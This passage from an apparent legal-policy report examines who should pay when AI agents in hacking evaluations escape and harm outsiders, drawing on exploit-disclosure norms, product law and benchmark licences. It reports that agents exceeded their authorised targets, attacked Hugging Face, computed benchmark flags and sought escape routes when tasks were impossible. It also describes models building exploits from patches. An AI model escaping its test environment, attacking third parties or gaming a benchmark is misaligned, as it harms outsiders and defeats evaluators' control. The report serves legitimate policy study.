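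The requirement of physical harm would probably defeat Hugging Face's claim in any case. Under the Restatement, physical harm is injury to people or damage to land and tangible belongings, while Hugging Face lost control of files and passwords. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to physical harm and not to data theft or financial loss, but thinks they could extend it, especially where an attack on computers has physical effects. A model that shut down a hospital's ventilators would cause physical harm. Deleting a company's records is a borderline case under this requirement too.

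Another comparison is the law on animals, under which American courts generally hold an owner strictly liable for physical harm if the owner knew, or had reason to know, that the animal was unusually dangerous for its kind. Developers now measure dangerous tendencies in their models. OpenAI's later finding that GPT-5.6 Sol often went beyond its authorised target would be good evidence of a known dangerous tendency in any future incident. This comparison deals with the problem of common use, but the victim would still need to show physical harm.

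### The argument for making careful testers pay

A legislature could impose strict liability even where courts would not. The case for doing so is that the tester creates the risk, profits from it and knows most about it, while the victim never agreed to it and cannot prove what went wrong. The tester should therefore pay for losses that occur despite reasonable care.

It is hard to dispute that the tester creates the risk. *Downwind of the Labs* (Mogull, 2026) compares the incidents to an industrial accident whose fumes drift over a neighbouring town. Hugging Face had no contract covering OpenAI's tests and had not accepted their risks, whereas businesses harmed when a cloud service fails have at least chosen to use it.

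If safety testing benefits everyone, including Hugging Face, as is usually argued, it is unfair to leave the whole loss with the one company that happened to be harmed. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* (1910), a ship's crew kept it tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the waves drove it against the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court thought the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay for the damage. The case shows that a person can act reasonably and still owe compensation, but it is only a partial precedent because the crew knowingly let the dock be damaged to save the ship, and no evaluator in 2026 knowingly protected its own property by damaging someone else's.

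The claim about profit is true of OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell the models they test. It is much weaker for AISI or a university group. The public gets most of the benefit from their work, so making these testers pay for every loss could stop worthwhile tests.

The earlier illustration, with 10,000 runs and an expected loss of $213,000, shows how. A network check that costs $50,000, or $5 a run, prevents nine-tenths of the loss and leaves about $2.13 a run. Outsiders bear that $2.13 under negligence law, but the evaluator pays it under strict liability, which brings the evaluator's cost to $7.13 a run, ignoring its other expenses. Suppose a run is worth $6 to the evaluator. If nobody else benefits, the run costs more than it is worth, and strict liability rightly stops it. If the results are also worth $3 to the public, the run is worth $9 and should go ahead, but the evaluator will still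 cancel it. A government could solve this by paying part of the compensation itself, which would be natural for a public body such as AISI.

The same figures help address the objection that care can reduce the risk. An evaluator will buy the $50,000 check if it expects to pay for all its accidents, or if courts would reliably find it negligent for leaving the check out. In either case, it won't buy a $300,000 precaution, because compensation would cost less. So if negligence law worked perfectly, strict liability would change who bears the remaining loss and how many tests people run, but not how carefully they run them.

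The main weakness of negligence law is that victims have trouble proving their case. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), which proposes a model law, argues that proving carelessness is an impossible burden when a few companies hold the evidence. "Impossible" is too strong, since courts can order a defendant to hand over documents, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published damaging admissions. But such litigation is expensive, and a small business would struggle to find out which alerts an evaluator had ignored.

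Making carelessness easier to prove might solve this problem without making careful testers pay. In the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan proposes letting a claimant reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model's behavior closely resembled a deliberate wrong or a crime. The attack on Hugging Face would easily qualify. A tester with good records could still persuade the jury that it had taken proper care, so the proposal helps victims of careless tests much more than victims of unavoidable accidents.

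The effect of strict liability on testing and disclosure is harder to predict. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) presents liability as a financial reason to look for risks and test for them before release, but Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits will discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks that are not yet well understood.

This objection applies at least as strongly to negligence. Under a negligence rule, a company that studies a danger and goes ahead anyway creates evidence against itself, whereas under strict liability it would owe the same compensation without that evidence. But strict liability gives an evaluator a new reason to keep quiet after an accident, because it would have to compensate any victim it told. Two of the organisations that Anthropic contacted in July had not noticed the attacks. If only one victim in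 three learned who was responsible, an evaluator would expect to pay for only a third of the harm it caused. A no-fault rule would therefore need a duty to notify victims, with penalties large enough that an evaluator would expect to lose more money by staying silent than by notifying them.

The argument for liability without fault is strongest for a developer that tests its own commercial models. It chooses how many tests to run, earns money from the models and can spread the cost across its customers. Making it pay the direct costs of an escape, such as investigating it and restoring systems, seems fair even if it was careful. The argument is weaker for public institutes, and weaker still for a benchmark author who has no control over the run.

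### Treating the model's intent as the company's

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online post written soon after the attack on Hugging Face, uses "no-fault liability" in a different sense. Under its proposal, whoever deploys a model would be responsible for the model's actions as if they had carried them out themselves. If a law requires intent, the court would ask whether the model had it. The proposal covers criminal as well as civil liability, so the law would treat OpenAI as though the company itself had hacked Hugging Face.

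Strict liability does not depend on anybody's state of mind, whereas this proposal often depends on the model's. The two can therefore lead to opposite results:

| What happens in a test | Negligence | Strict liability | Model's acts and intent treated as the company's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Despite reasonable care, a model knowingly breaks into a company and deletes its records | No compensation | Compensation | Compensation and possible criminal charges |
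| Despite reasonable care, a model deletes the same records in the honest and reasonable belief that the company is fictional | No compensation | Compensation | Probably neither |
| Despite reasonable care, a model knowingly breaks in but causes no loss | No compensation | No compensation | Possible criminal charges |

The second case is a serious weakness of the proposal. The company's loss is the same whatever the model believed, yet its compensation would depend on how a court interpreted the model's reasoning. Anthropic spent weeks studying its own models' records and still had to revise its view of what they believed. A court would find this even harder, and developers would have a reason to train models to express innocent beliefs.

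One commenter on the post objected that if a dog bites someone, the owner should pay the medical bills, but the law should not treat the owner as having bitten the victim. The post's supporters replied that an AI agent is more like an employee than a dog. That comparison supports their case less than they want because, as another commenter pointed out, prosecutors rarely charge a company over a single employee's misconduct.

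The comparison with employees also causes a problem in civil law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that an employer is liable for what an employee does only if the employee has committed a legal wrong. A model cannot commit one unless the law gives it duties. A legislature could create such duties, or tell courts to treat the model as if it were human, but strict liability makes both steps unnecessary.

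### Europe's product liability rules

The European Union has a form of liability without fault for software. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, expressly treats software as a product and applies to products that businesses place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but they need not prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. UK Human Rights Blog calls this "qualified" strict liability because deciding what safety people may expect raises some of the same questions as a negligence case.

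The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. It must presume a defect if the defendant refuses, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. These provisions would help someone suing an AI company, but the directive is unlikely to cover harm from a hacking test.

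The EU's product liability directive may not cover unreleased models, because a manufacturer has a defence if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Placing a product on the market means first supplying it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. Putting it into service means first using it there in the course of a commercial activity, if nobody has already placed it on the market. OpenAI had not released the research model behind most of the agents in July, so even with the directive in force it would probably have had this defence if it ran the tests outside the EU. A developer that tests an unreleased model inside the EU would be in a weaker position, because a court might treat the test as the model's first commercial use. GPT-5.6 Sol was a released product, but OpenAI could argue that it had never supplied the version with reduced refusals to anyone.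 It is less clear whether the defence applies when a developer gives an outside firm access to an unreleased model, because supply can count even when it is free.

Under the directive, only natural persons, not businesses, can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. The directive does not cover property that the owner uses exclusively for work or data used for professional purposes. Neither Hugging Face nor a dental clinic that lost its booking system could claim. A person whose family photographs a model had deleted might have a claim, but someone whose private files it had only copied probably would not.

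A benchmark author who gives the work away is also unlikely to be liable. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university group added restrictions to its licence, its software might no longer be open source, but it would probably still fall outside the directive because non-commercial supply does not place a product on the market. A firm that provides a free benchmark to attract customers could not rely on this, because an activity can be commercial even if the firm charges nothing.

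The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have been more useful to businesses because it was not limited to consumers. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had led to the AI system's harmful output. But it would not have introduced strict liability, so a careful tester would still have owed nothing.

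The 2026 incidents have revived the debate. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that several members of the European Parliament see gaps in the law when large companies run experiments that harm people or businesses. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, maintains that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. The Act provides for fines, but these do not compensate victims.

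Liability without fault is even narrower in British law. According to the UK Human Rights Blog, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not count software as a product and benefits only consumers. The Law Commission is reviewing the Act.

### Proposals in the United States

The Trump administration favours liability but opposes most new rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new regulation. On 9 October, the administration's new AI task force said that companies must disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm". Taken literally, this would require even a careful company to pay, but the statement is not a law, and the task force did not specify the consequences of refusing. Eastland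 also reports that few precedents establish who pays for damage by rogue agents or how careful a developer has to be.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that ordinary tort law could adapt to AI, but he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A week later, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care (Stanciuc, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). The draft would also make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

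This would be a major change for a company in Hugging Face's position, which would no longer have to prove that OpenAI was careless. But the draft would help such a company in practice only if it covers models that their developers are still testing and counts stolen data and clean-up costs as harm. Stanciuc mentions no exception for testing, but a one-sentence summary is weak evidence of a bill's scope.

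The SAFE AI Act, another discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The July attack closely fits that description. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, so it is clearly meant to address models under development. The liability provision may still not cover tests, because a bill can regulate development in one part and limit compensation to released products in another. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

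Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have chosen a rule based on fault. Their bill would make both developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Before the bill's introduction, Hawley described the standard as reckless design by developers and reckless deployment by users, while Stanciuc describes a duty on developers to place reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills. Under either version, a careful tester would not have to pay. But Stanciuc's version could cause problems for evaluators, who remove those limits on purpose, unless it made an exception for tests.

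The Future of Life Institute's model law would impose strict liability only for catastrophes, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in a single event or over 12 months. It would apply only to developers of the most powerful models and would exempt universities, which would protect academics who create a benchmark. None of the 2026 victims came close to the threshold, so the law would not have helped them. The high threshold also fits poorly with the institute's argument about evidence, because a small company is less able than the victims of a national disaster to investigate what happened inside a laboratory.

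A bill meant to cover hacking tests would have to make developers liable from the first time they run a model. If liability began only at release, the bill would not cover the internal research model that OpenAI ran in July.

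## Publishing exploit code: what its norms imply for benchmark authors

Most proposed liability rules target developers, so benchmark authors would still face only ordinary negligence law, and it is unclear how much care they owe under it. Security researchers have argued since the 1990s about a similar case, in which someone publishes attack code that a stranger later uses. They have come to excuse the publisher under certain conditions, and benchmark authors can ask for the same treatment if their case is similar enough.

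### From full disclosure to deadlines

In the early 1990s, a researcher who found a flaw usually reported it privately to the software's maker or to a coordinating body such as CERT at Carnegie Mellon University. Makers often took months to respond, and meanwhile users did not know they were exposed. From 1993, researchers could tell everyone at once on the Bugtraq mailing list, often with a proof-of-concept exploit, working code showing that an attacker could use the flaw. Supporters of this practice, called full disclosure, argued that attackers often knew about the flaws already and that companies fixed them only when embarrassed. Software makers answered that it helped attackers who could never have found the flaws themselves. They preferred coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the maker first and publishes later.

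Coordinated disclosure originally let the software's maker decide how long researchers waited before publishing a flaw. Google's researchers worked this way for over a decade, but Project Zero (2019), the Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, reports that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team therefore gave makers 90 days, after which it would publish whether or not a fix existed. By July 2025 it had applied this deadline to 2,131 flaws, and the makers had fixed all but 95 before publication.

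Until recently, Project Zero also waited 30 days after a fix before publishing the details, to give users time to install it. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced in November that the team would drop this wait and publish a set number of days after reporting the flaw to the maker. The number is 90 for now, 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028. Under the 90-day deadline, a flaw fixed on day 85 will become public on day 90 instead of day 115, but one fixed on day 10 will stay private until day 90 instead of day 40, unless the maker asks for earlier publication.

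Researchers also came to accept publishing finished attack tools. In 2003 H. D. Moore released Metasploit, a free collection of exploits that all work through one interface, and the security firm Rapid7 bought it in 2009. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems, and the testers use Metasploit to check whether a flaw is really dangerous on those systems. Criminals use it too. Most of its exploits are for flaws that already have a fix, and a version too weak for criminals would be of little use to testers.

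A dispute in March 2021 showed the limits of this tolerance. Chinese government hackers and others were breaking into Microsoft Exchange email servers through four flaws, and many owners had not yet installed Microsoft's fix. Vice's *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on Github* reports that the researcher Nguyen Jang then posted code that combined two of the flaws into a working attack. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, removed it within hours. According to CyberScoop, Nguyen argued that the code would prompt organisations to act. A critic in Ars Technica's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities* called the release of a complete attack "recklessness". GitHub said that it valued such code for research but had removed this example because attackers were exploiting a recently disclosed flaw.

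After a month of public comment, GitHub adopted rules that expressly allow exploit research (*Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research*, 2021). GitHub assumes that people who post such code mean well, but forbids using the site in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause harm such as downtime or data loss. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, it may restrict access to research code, usually by requiring a login, to disrupt an attack under way. The owner can appeal. GitHub recommends, but does not require, that owners describe the danger in a disclaimer and give a contact address.

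### Evidence on attacks and fixes

There is fairly good evidence that disclosure speeds up fixes. Arora and colleagues found in 2010 that a software maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once a flaw was public. Project Zero reports that one maker's response became 40% faster over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its updates, but these are two selected examples with no comparison group.

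Attacks also increase after a flaw is disclosed. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) summarises a study in which Bilge and Dumitraş searched records from 11 million computers for flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. They found 18. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and their volume then rose by up to 100,000-fold. Disclosure therefore exposed many more people, although secrecy had not protected the early victims. But the study measured the effect of disclosing a flaw. Publishing exploit code as well may add a lot to that effect or very little.

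It is hard to tell how much published exploit code contributes to attacks. Householder and colleagues found public exploit code for 3,164 of 75,807 flaws, or about 4%. The median delay before its publication was two days and the mean was 91. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy report a median of 610 days for flaws that attackers have used and whose exploit code appeared after disclosure, so the measured delay depends heavily on which flaws a study includes. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) recorded attacks on 3.7% of the flaws it covered between June 2016 and June 2018. Its method for predicting attacks uses both published exploit code and ready-made modules such as Metasploit's. But published code may predict attacks without causing them, because the flaws that interest researchers also tend to interest criminals.

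In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) studied a group of large US firms that received early access to Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 to find flaws in their own and open-source software. He compared them with 26 large firms outside China that did not yet have the model, using flaws published between January 2024 and May 2026. After the launch, the firms with access disclosed at least two-thirds more flaws, and the number of flaws with public exploit code rose roughly in proportion. But the number that attackers exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month.

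A larger supply of exploit code therefore did not bring a matching increase in attacks. Mosk thinks this is because attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws likely to bring the best return. This is plausible, but his figures rule out only a doubling of attacks, not a moderate rise. He also did not test the effect of public code directly by comparing flaws that had it with similar flaws that did not.

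Poor records make that test hard to carry out. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation and found that 1,041 of the exploitation dates fell on days when someone added a backlog of entries to a catalogue. In their first measurement, 40% of the exploitation dates were publication dates for exploit code, which a data collector had recorded as exploitation dates by mistake. Anyone using those dates would have concluded that attacks began on the day of publication, whether or not they did.

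Defenders can also use published code to recognise an attack. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) describes a tool that converts public exploits into rules for finding intrusions in a company's logs. For 33 flaws that had both a Python exploit and a published detection rule, the exploit came first by a median of 22 days. Defenders with such a tool could have used that time to look for intruders, while those without it had no published rule and attackers already had working code.

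### What AI has changed

Most of this evidence dates from a time when writing an exploit took a specialist days or weeks. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how quickly Anthropic's models could write exploits from little more than a security patch, which shows what the maker changed and so where the flaw was. Claude Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits in about 12 hours from 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. Firefox users waited a median of 19 days for the release containing those patches. The model built another 8 exploits from 21 patches for the Windows kernel, whose source code is secret. The Firefox test used only the JavaScript engine, not the whole browser, and an actual attacker would still have to find targets and avoid detection.

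Models that anyone can download have since done similar work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 report in which one of them, GLM 5.3, built exploits from Firefox fixes that developers had published but users had not yet received. *Aftershock* (2026) reports that AI agents can turn known flaws in the Linux kernel into exploits for Android phones.

| Work | Starting point | Model | Approximate cost per exploit |
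|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Windows kernel patches | Claude Mythos Preview | $2,000 |
| Epoch AI | Firefox fixes awaiting release | GLM 5.3 | $1,000 |
| *Aftershock* | Known Linux kernel flaws | AI agents | Hundreds of dollars |

Attackers often have time to build an exploit from a patch before the flaw is officially announced. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 flaws with patches on GitHub and found that in 97.1% of cases the fix was public before the flaw appeared in the international register, by a median of 18 days. Sometimes attackers don't even need a patch. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose agents found an unpatched flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about".

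Withholding exploit code for a patched flaw therefore protects users less than it used to, because an attacker can get an equivalent for the price of a laptop. Silvanovich concludes that waiting after a patch no longer achieves anything. Anthropic is more cautious. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time makers have to fix flaws from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January. But the company will still wait 30 days after a patch before sharing full technical details. Silvanovich is probably right about well-equipped attackers, but Anthropic's rule may still hold back those who would not pay even a few hundred dollars.

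Exploits that are easy to generate also weaken one argument for publishing, since defenders who want code to test a system can generate it themselves. They undermine Project Zero's long-standing assurance that its proof-of-concept code needs substantial further work before anyone can attack with it, because AI models can now do much of that work.

For the same reason, omitting finished exploits from ExploitGym protects less than it did, but the triggering inputs it supplies are also easier to obtain. Mythos Preview produced its first triggering input from a Firefox patch in about 12 minutes. So the benchmark probably gives a well-equipped attacker little that the public patches do not already provide, and its collection of 898 starting points mainly helps amateurs who have only weak models.

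### The norm behind these practices

Project Zero, Metasploit and GitHub differ in their details, but one norm fits all three. Publishing exploit code is acceptable if it has real defensive value, the software's maker has had fair warning, and the code does no more than its purpose requires. If someone later commits a crime with code published on these terms, the criminal carries most of the blame for choosing to attack that victim. The publisher did not want the attack and could have prevented it only by withholding the code from defenders too.

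Nguyen's release shows how important the last condition is. Microsoft knew about the flaws and had issued a fix, and an owner could have used the code to check a server. But the code was a complete attack, published while criminals were looking for one and many servers were still vulnerable. A program that only tested for the flaws would have served most owners just as well. Project Zero draws a similar distinction, conceding that criminals may quickly reuse a "full chain" exploit, meaning code that carries out every step of an attack.

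### Where a benchmark fits the norm

A stranger who downloads ExploitGym and uses it to break into a company is in the same position as a criminal who uses published exploit code. The benchmark has defensive value because developers need benchmarks to decide what safeguards a model requires. The flaws it includes are already known, and the team removed the details of how to exploit them. If these conditions hold, the benchmark's authors deserve the same protection as other security researchers.

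Known flaws can still be dangerous, though. When the Linux kernel's developers fix a flaw, phone makers still have to pass the fix on to their customers, and *Aftershock* describes the delay as a critical liability now that exploits take so little to produce. A benchmark author who includes recent kernel flaws should find out whether popular devices still have them. A model may also capture the flag through a flaw other than the one supplied. If nobody has reported that flaw before, whoever ran the test owes the software's maker the same warning that a human discoverer would.

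The comparison is much weaker when the evaluator means no harm, as in all the incidents of 2026. Publishers of exploit code escape most of the blame because someone else chose to do harm. OpenAI's staff did not decide to attack Hugging Face. They can be blamed for carelessness, but a laboratory that had taken every reasonable precaution could not be blamed even for that. In that case, the benchmark's authors would not be guilty merely because nobody else was. But they could no longer blame a wrongdoer, and would have to show that their own work was careful.

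Exploit code harms an outsider when someone uses it against a system that its publisher never had in mind. A benchmark can lead to harm when an evaluator uses it as its author intended, by giving the tasks to a capable agent and letting it work. People expect more of a manufacturer when a product causes harm in its intended use. A knife maker is not responsible for a stabbing, but a ladder maker may be responsible if a rung breaks under someone climbing it. The comparison is imperfect because an agent escapes through a fault in the evaluator's machines, not in the benchmark. But an impossible task is a fault in the benchmark, and OpenAI's figures suggest that such tasks made its agents more likely to look for a way to escape.

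Benchmark authors also have more reason to expect surprises than people who publish exploits, because an AI agent may abandon the approach it was given, whereas a published exploit does much the same thing every time. In May, ExploitGym's authors had only weak evidence that this could endanger outsiders. Anyone who has released a hacking benchmark since July has had far stronger evidence.

Authors can reasonably reply that the laboratories already know all this. American courts accept a similar argument about products. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), the California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer had no duty to warn a trained air-conditioning technician about a toxic gas hazard that people in his trade knew about or should have known about. OpenAI knew more than any university group about how its agents behaved and did not need advice to seal its network. But unless the authors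 told OpenAI which tasks they suspected were impossible, it could not know. The general caution in the ExploitGym paper counts in the authors' favour, although it helps an evaluator less than a label on the task would.

### What the law forbids

Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act, reproduced on the official page *Computer misuse offences*, makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply an article, which can be a program or data, intending that someone use it for a hacking offence. It is also an offence to supply one "believing that it is likely to be used" in that way. The official notes to the *Police and Justice Act 2006*, which added the section, give the maximum sentence as two years in prison.

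For the offence based on belief, a prosecutor has to prove that the supplier actually believed criminal use was likely. The offence worried security researchers because anyone who publishes an exploit knows that a criminal might use it, but knowing that misuse is possible is not enough. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance tells prosecutors to consider whether people widely use the tool for legitimate purposes and whether its maker designed it solely for crime. Both factors favour an openly published benchmark. Its author would be at greater legal risk if they learned that a particular applicant was a criminal and sent the files anyway.

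Section 3A has almost no bearing on accidents during testing. It requires an intention or belief that somebody will commit a hacking offence, and an evaluator that does not knowingly enter anyone else's computer does not commit one. An author could therefore give a benchmark to a laboratory known to be careless without breaking this law.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a U.S. federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The following year, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, reasoning that the government could regulate the program's function. A paper about a benchmark therefore probably has stronger protection than the software that sets up the targets and scores the attacks.

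American courts are also reluctant to award damages for harm caused by published information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopaedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court ruled for the publisher, holding that the ideas in a book are not a product and that a publisher has no duty to check them. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which pilots use much as they use a compass and which other courts had treated as products. It suggested that software might count as a product too. A benchmark that evaluators install and run is more like a chart than a book. The court also did not decide what duty the encyclopaedia's authors owed, so the ruling gives benchmark authors only limited reassurance.

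Export controls are a less obvious restriction on publishing exploit code. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which some forty countries coordinate such controls, extended them to tools and technical knowledge for "intrusion software". Researchers objected that they might need a licence to report a flaw to a foreign company, and in 2017 the members exempted knowledge exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. The exemption does not clearly cover a benchmark, because it is for communication with people who are dealing with the flaw or the attack.

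American authors can usually rely on a broader rule, which exempts most publicly available software and information from the export regulations if anyone may pass it on. But a dataset does not count as published if, as a precaution, its authors give it only to approved applicants and forbid them to share it. Sending it to a foreign laboratory might then require a licence if its contents fall under the controls, although an exception the Commerce Department introduced in 2021 would cover many such transfers.

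### What an author owes

None of these laws requires an author to make a benchmark safe to run. That duty has to come from negligence law and from what researchers can fairly expect of one another, and it should cover only what the author knows or controls. The author owes users warnings, safe defaults and fixes for known defects, but does not have to secure the evaluator's network.

The most useful warnings tell evaluators what they could not easily find out themselves. For each task, a benchmark author should say whether anyone has solved it by the intended route. ExploitGym's creators gave Wijk and colleagues an estimate of how many targets are impossible, and that estimate should appear next to the tasks, where the person setting up a run will see it. The author should also mention that agents have attacked outsiders during earlier tests, if only because a university group or a small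 firm may know less about this than OpenAI does.

Defaults matter because evaluators often run a benchmark without changing them. If ExploitGym had generated a new secret value for each installation instead of using a default, OpenAI's agents could not have computed the flags as they did. It is uncertain whether that would have protected Hugging Face, since agents without the answers would have had a different reason to look for them. Still, the change takes almost no effort, and it makes fault easier to establish, because an evaluator that replaces a safe setting with a dangerous one has made that choice itself.

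An author who learns of a defect after release should correct it or at least tell users. American product law recognises a comparable duty to warn after a sale if the risk is substantial and the seller can reach the people affected. Security researchers expect software makers to meet deadlines, so they should accept one for their own datasets. Anthropic will allow thirty days for serious software flaws, which should be enough time to label a task that the author knows is broken.

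Academic projects also end when students graduate or grants run out. An author who can no longer maintain a benchmark should say so publicly, so that evaluators know they have to check the tasks themselves. Some evaluators will keep running old copies whatever the author does, and one that does so after reading about a defect takes over responsibility for it.

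## What licence conditions can and cannot do

A benchmark author can also attach terms to the benchmark, to limit their own liability or to make evaluators take precautions. These terms usually go in a licence, which is a copyright owner's permission to do things that copyright law would otherwise forbid, such as copying or sharing a program. A licence can also be part of a contract, in which the user makes promises in return for access.

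A contract binds only those who agree to it, and a court may decide that a user never agreed. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a US appeals court refused to hold a customer to terms linked at the bottom of a bookseller's web pages, because nothing had prompted him to read them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that many usage policies for AI models have the same weakness. The paper reports that only 21.2% of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face mentioned a usage policy in their documentation.

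A signature or a click is better evidence that a user agreed to a licence. Visitors to Hugging Face's *HarmProfile*, a dataset of harmful prompts and responses, must log in and accept conditions to open the files. But the owner of a system that a model attacks usually hasn't agreed to anything.

### The Apache and MIT disclaimers

Huang (2026), in *When the Model Cheats by Hacking the Exam*, reports that ExploitGym's code is under the Apache License 2.0, while its task data keep the licences of the projects they came from. CyberGym is also under Apache 2.0, according to its repository page, sunblaze-ucb's *CyberGym*. Companies reprint this standard text unchanged, as in StarkWare's *Apache License* and a Canon photocopier manual. The licence lets anyone use, change and share the work for any purpose, but people who pass on copies have a few duties, such as keeping the copyright notices.

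Under section 7, users receive the work without any warranty, must judge for themselves whether a use is appropriate, and bear the risk. Section 8 excludes compensation even for negligence, but it covers only a contributor's being "liable to You", meaning the user. It makes exceptions where the law requires them, such as for deliberate or grossly negligent acts. Under Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and can exclude liability for other damage caused by its negligence only if that is reasonable.

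If an agent running a free benchmark wrecks the evaluator's own network, the evaluator would probably recover nothing from the benchmark's author. If the agent wipes a dental clinic's booking system, the licence's disclaimer does not protect the author from the clinic's claim, because the clinic never accepted the disclaimer. The clinic must still prove that the author was negligent, which is difficult even where no disclaimer applies.

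The MIT licence, as reproduced in the software package PersonaGym, looks broader because it excludes the authors' liability for "any claim" without specifying who brings it. That wording makes no difference to the clinic, which did not agree to the MIT licence either.

An evaluator that has compensated the clinic might try to recover part of the money from the benchmark's author, who could cite the disclaimer and reply that the evaluator accepted the benchmark at its own risk. The disclaimer might also apply to a victim that is itself a user, as Hugging Face arguably is because it hosts CyberGym's data. But Hugging Face's loss in July came from OpenAI's use of a benchmark, not its own, and courts tend to read such exclusions narrowly.

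Section 9 applies only to people who redistribute the work and choose to offer a warranty, an indemnity or similar extra protection. They must do so on their own behalf and cover any liability that their offer causes the original contributors. A security firm that sold a packaged version of ExploitGym and guaranteed its clients against damage would have to protect the authors from claims based on that guarantee, but not from a claim that the authors had mislabelled a task. OpenAI ran the benchmark internally and, as far as anyone has reported, offered no such guarantee, so section 9 gives the authors no claim against it.

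Some data licences extend the disclaimer to people who get the data second-hand. The Open Use of Data Agreement, which the Linux Foundation hosts, requires anyone who passes on the data to impose terms that limit the original providers' liability at least as broadly as the agreement itself does. This protects an author against those later users, but a bystander is still not a party to the agreement.

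### Limits on purpose

Other licences restrict what people may do with a dataset. Nuix's *Proprietary Dataset License Agreement* (2025) lets people use the dataset only to demonstrate the company's software, train others to use that software, and improve the dataset for those purposes. AgentHarm, a public set of 110 malicious tasks for AI agents, apparently has a clause limiting its use to improving the safety and security of AI systems.

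Such a clause excludes a fraudster who wants the tasks as a source of ideas. It would not have excluded OpenAI in July, because measuring a model's hacking ability in order to choose its safeguards is safety work. The other evaluators whose tests harmed or endangered outsiders in 2026 could also claim a safety purpose. The problem was how they ran the tests. HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting software flaws, has a more useful definition of good-faith AI research, which requires testers to work in a way designed to avoid harm. An evaluator that never checked its network might not meet it.

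AgentHarm's design protects outsiders better than its licence terms could. It gives agents imitation tools with no side effects, so an agent that emails a passport forger reaches nobody. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) concede that this makes the tasks easier and less realistic. ExploitGym could not use the same method because it tests whether exploits work on real software.

A statement of purpose outside the licence has even less force. Wang and colleagues describe ExploitGym as strictly for research and evaluation, but the Apache 2.0 licence contains no such limit. The original ExploitBench project, whose tasks use flaws in the V8 browser engine, advises against using those tasks to train models by reinforcement learning. According to SourcePulse's *exploitbench*, the project's documentation does not specify a licence, so it is unclear whether anyone has to follow that advice.

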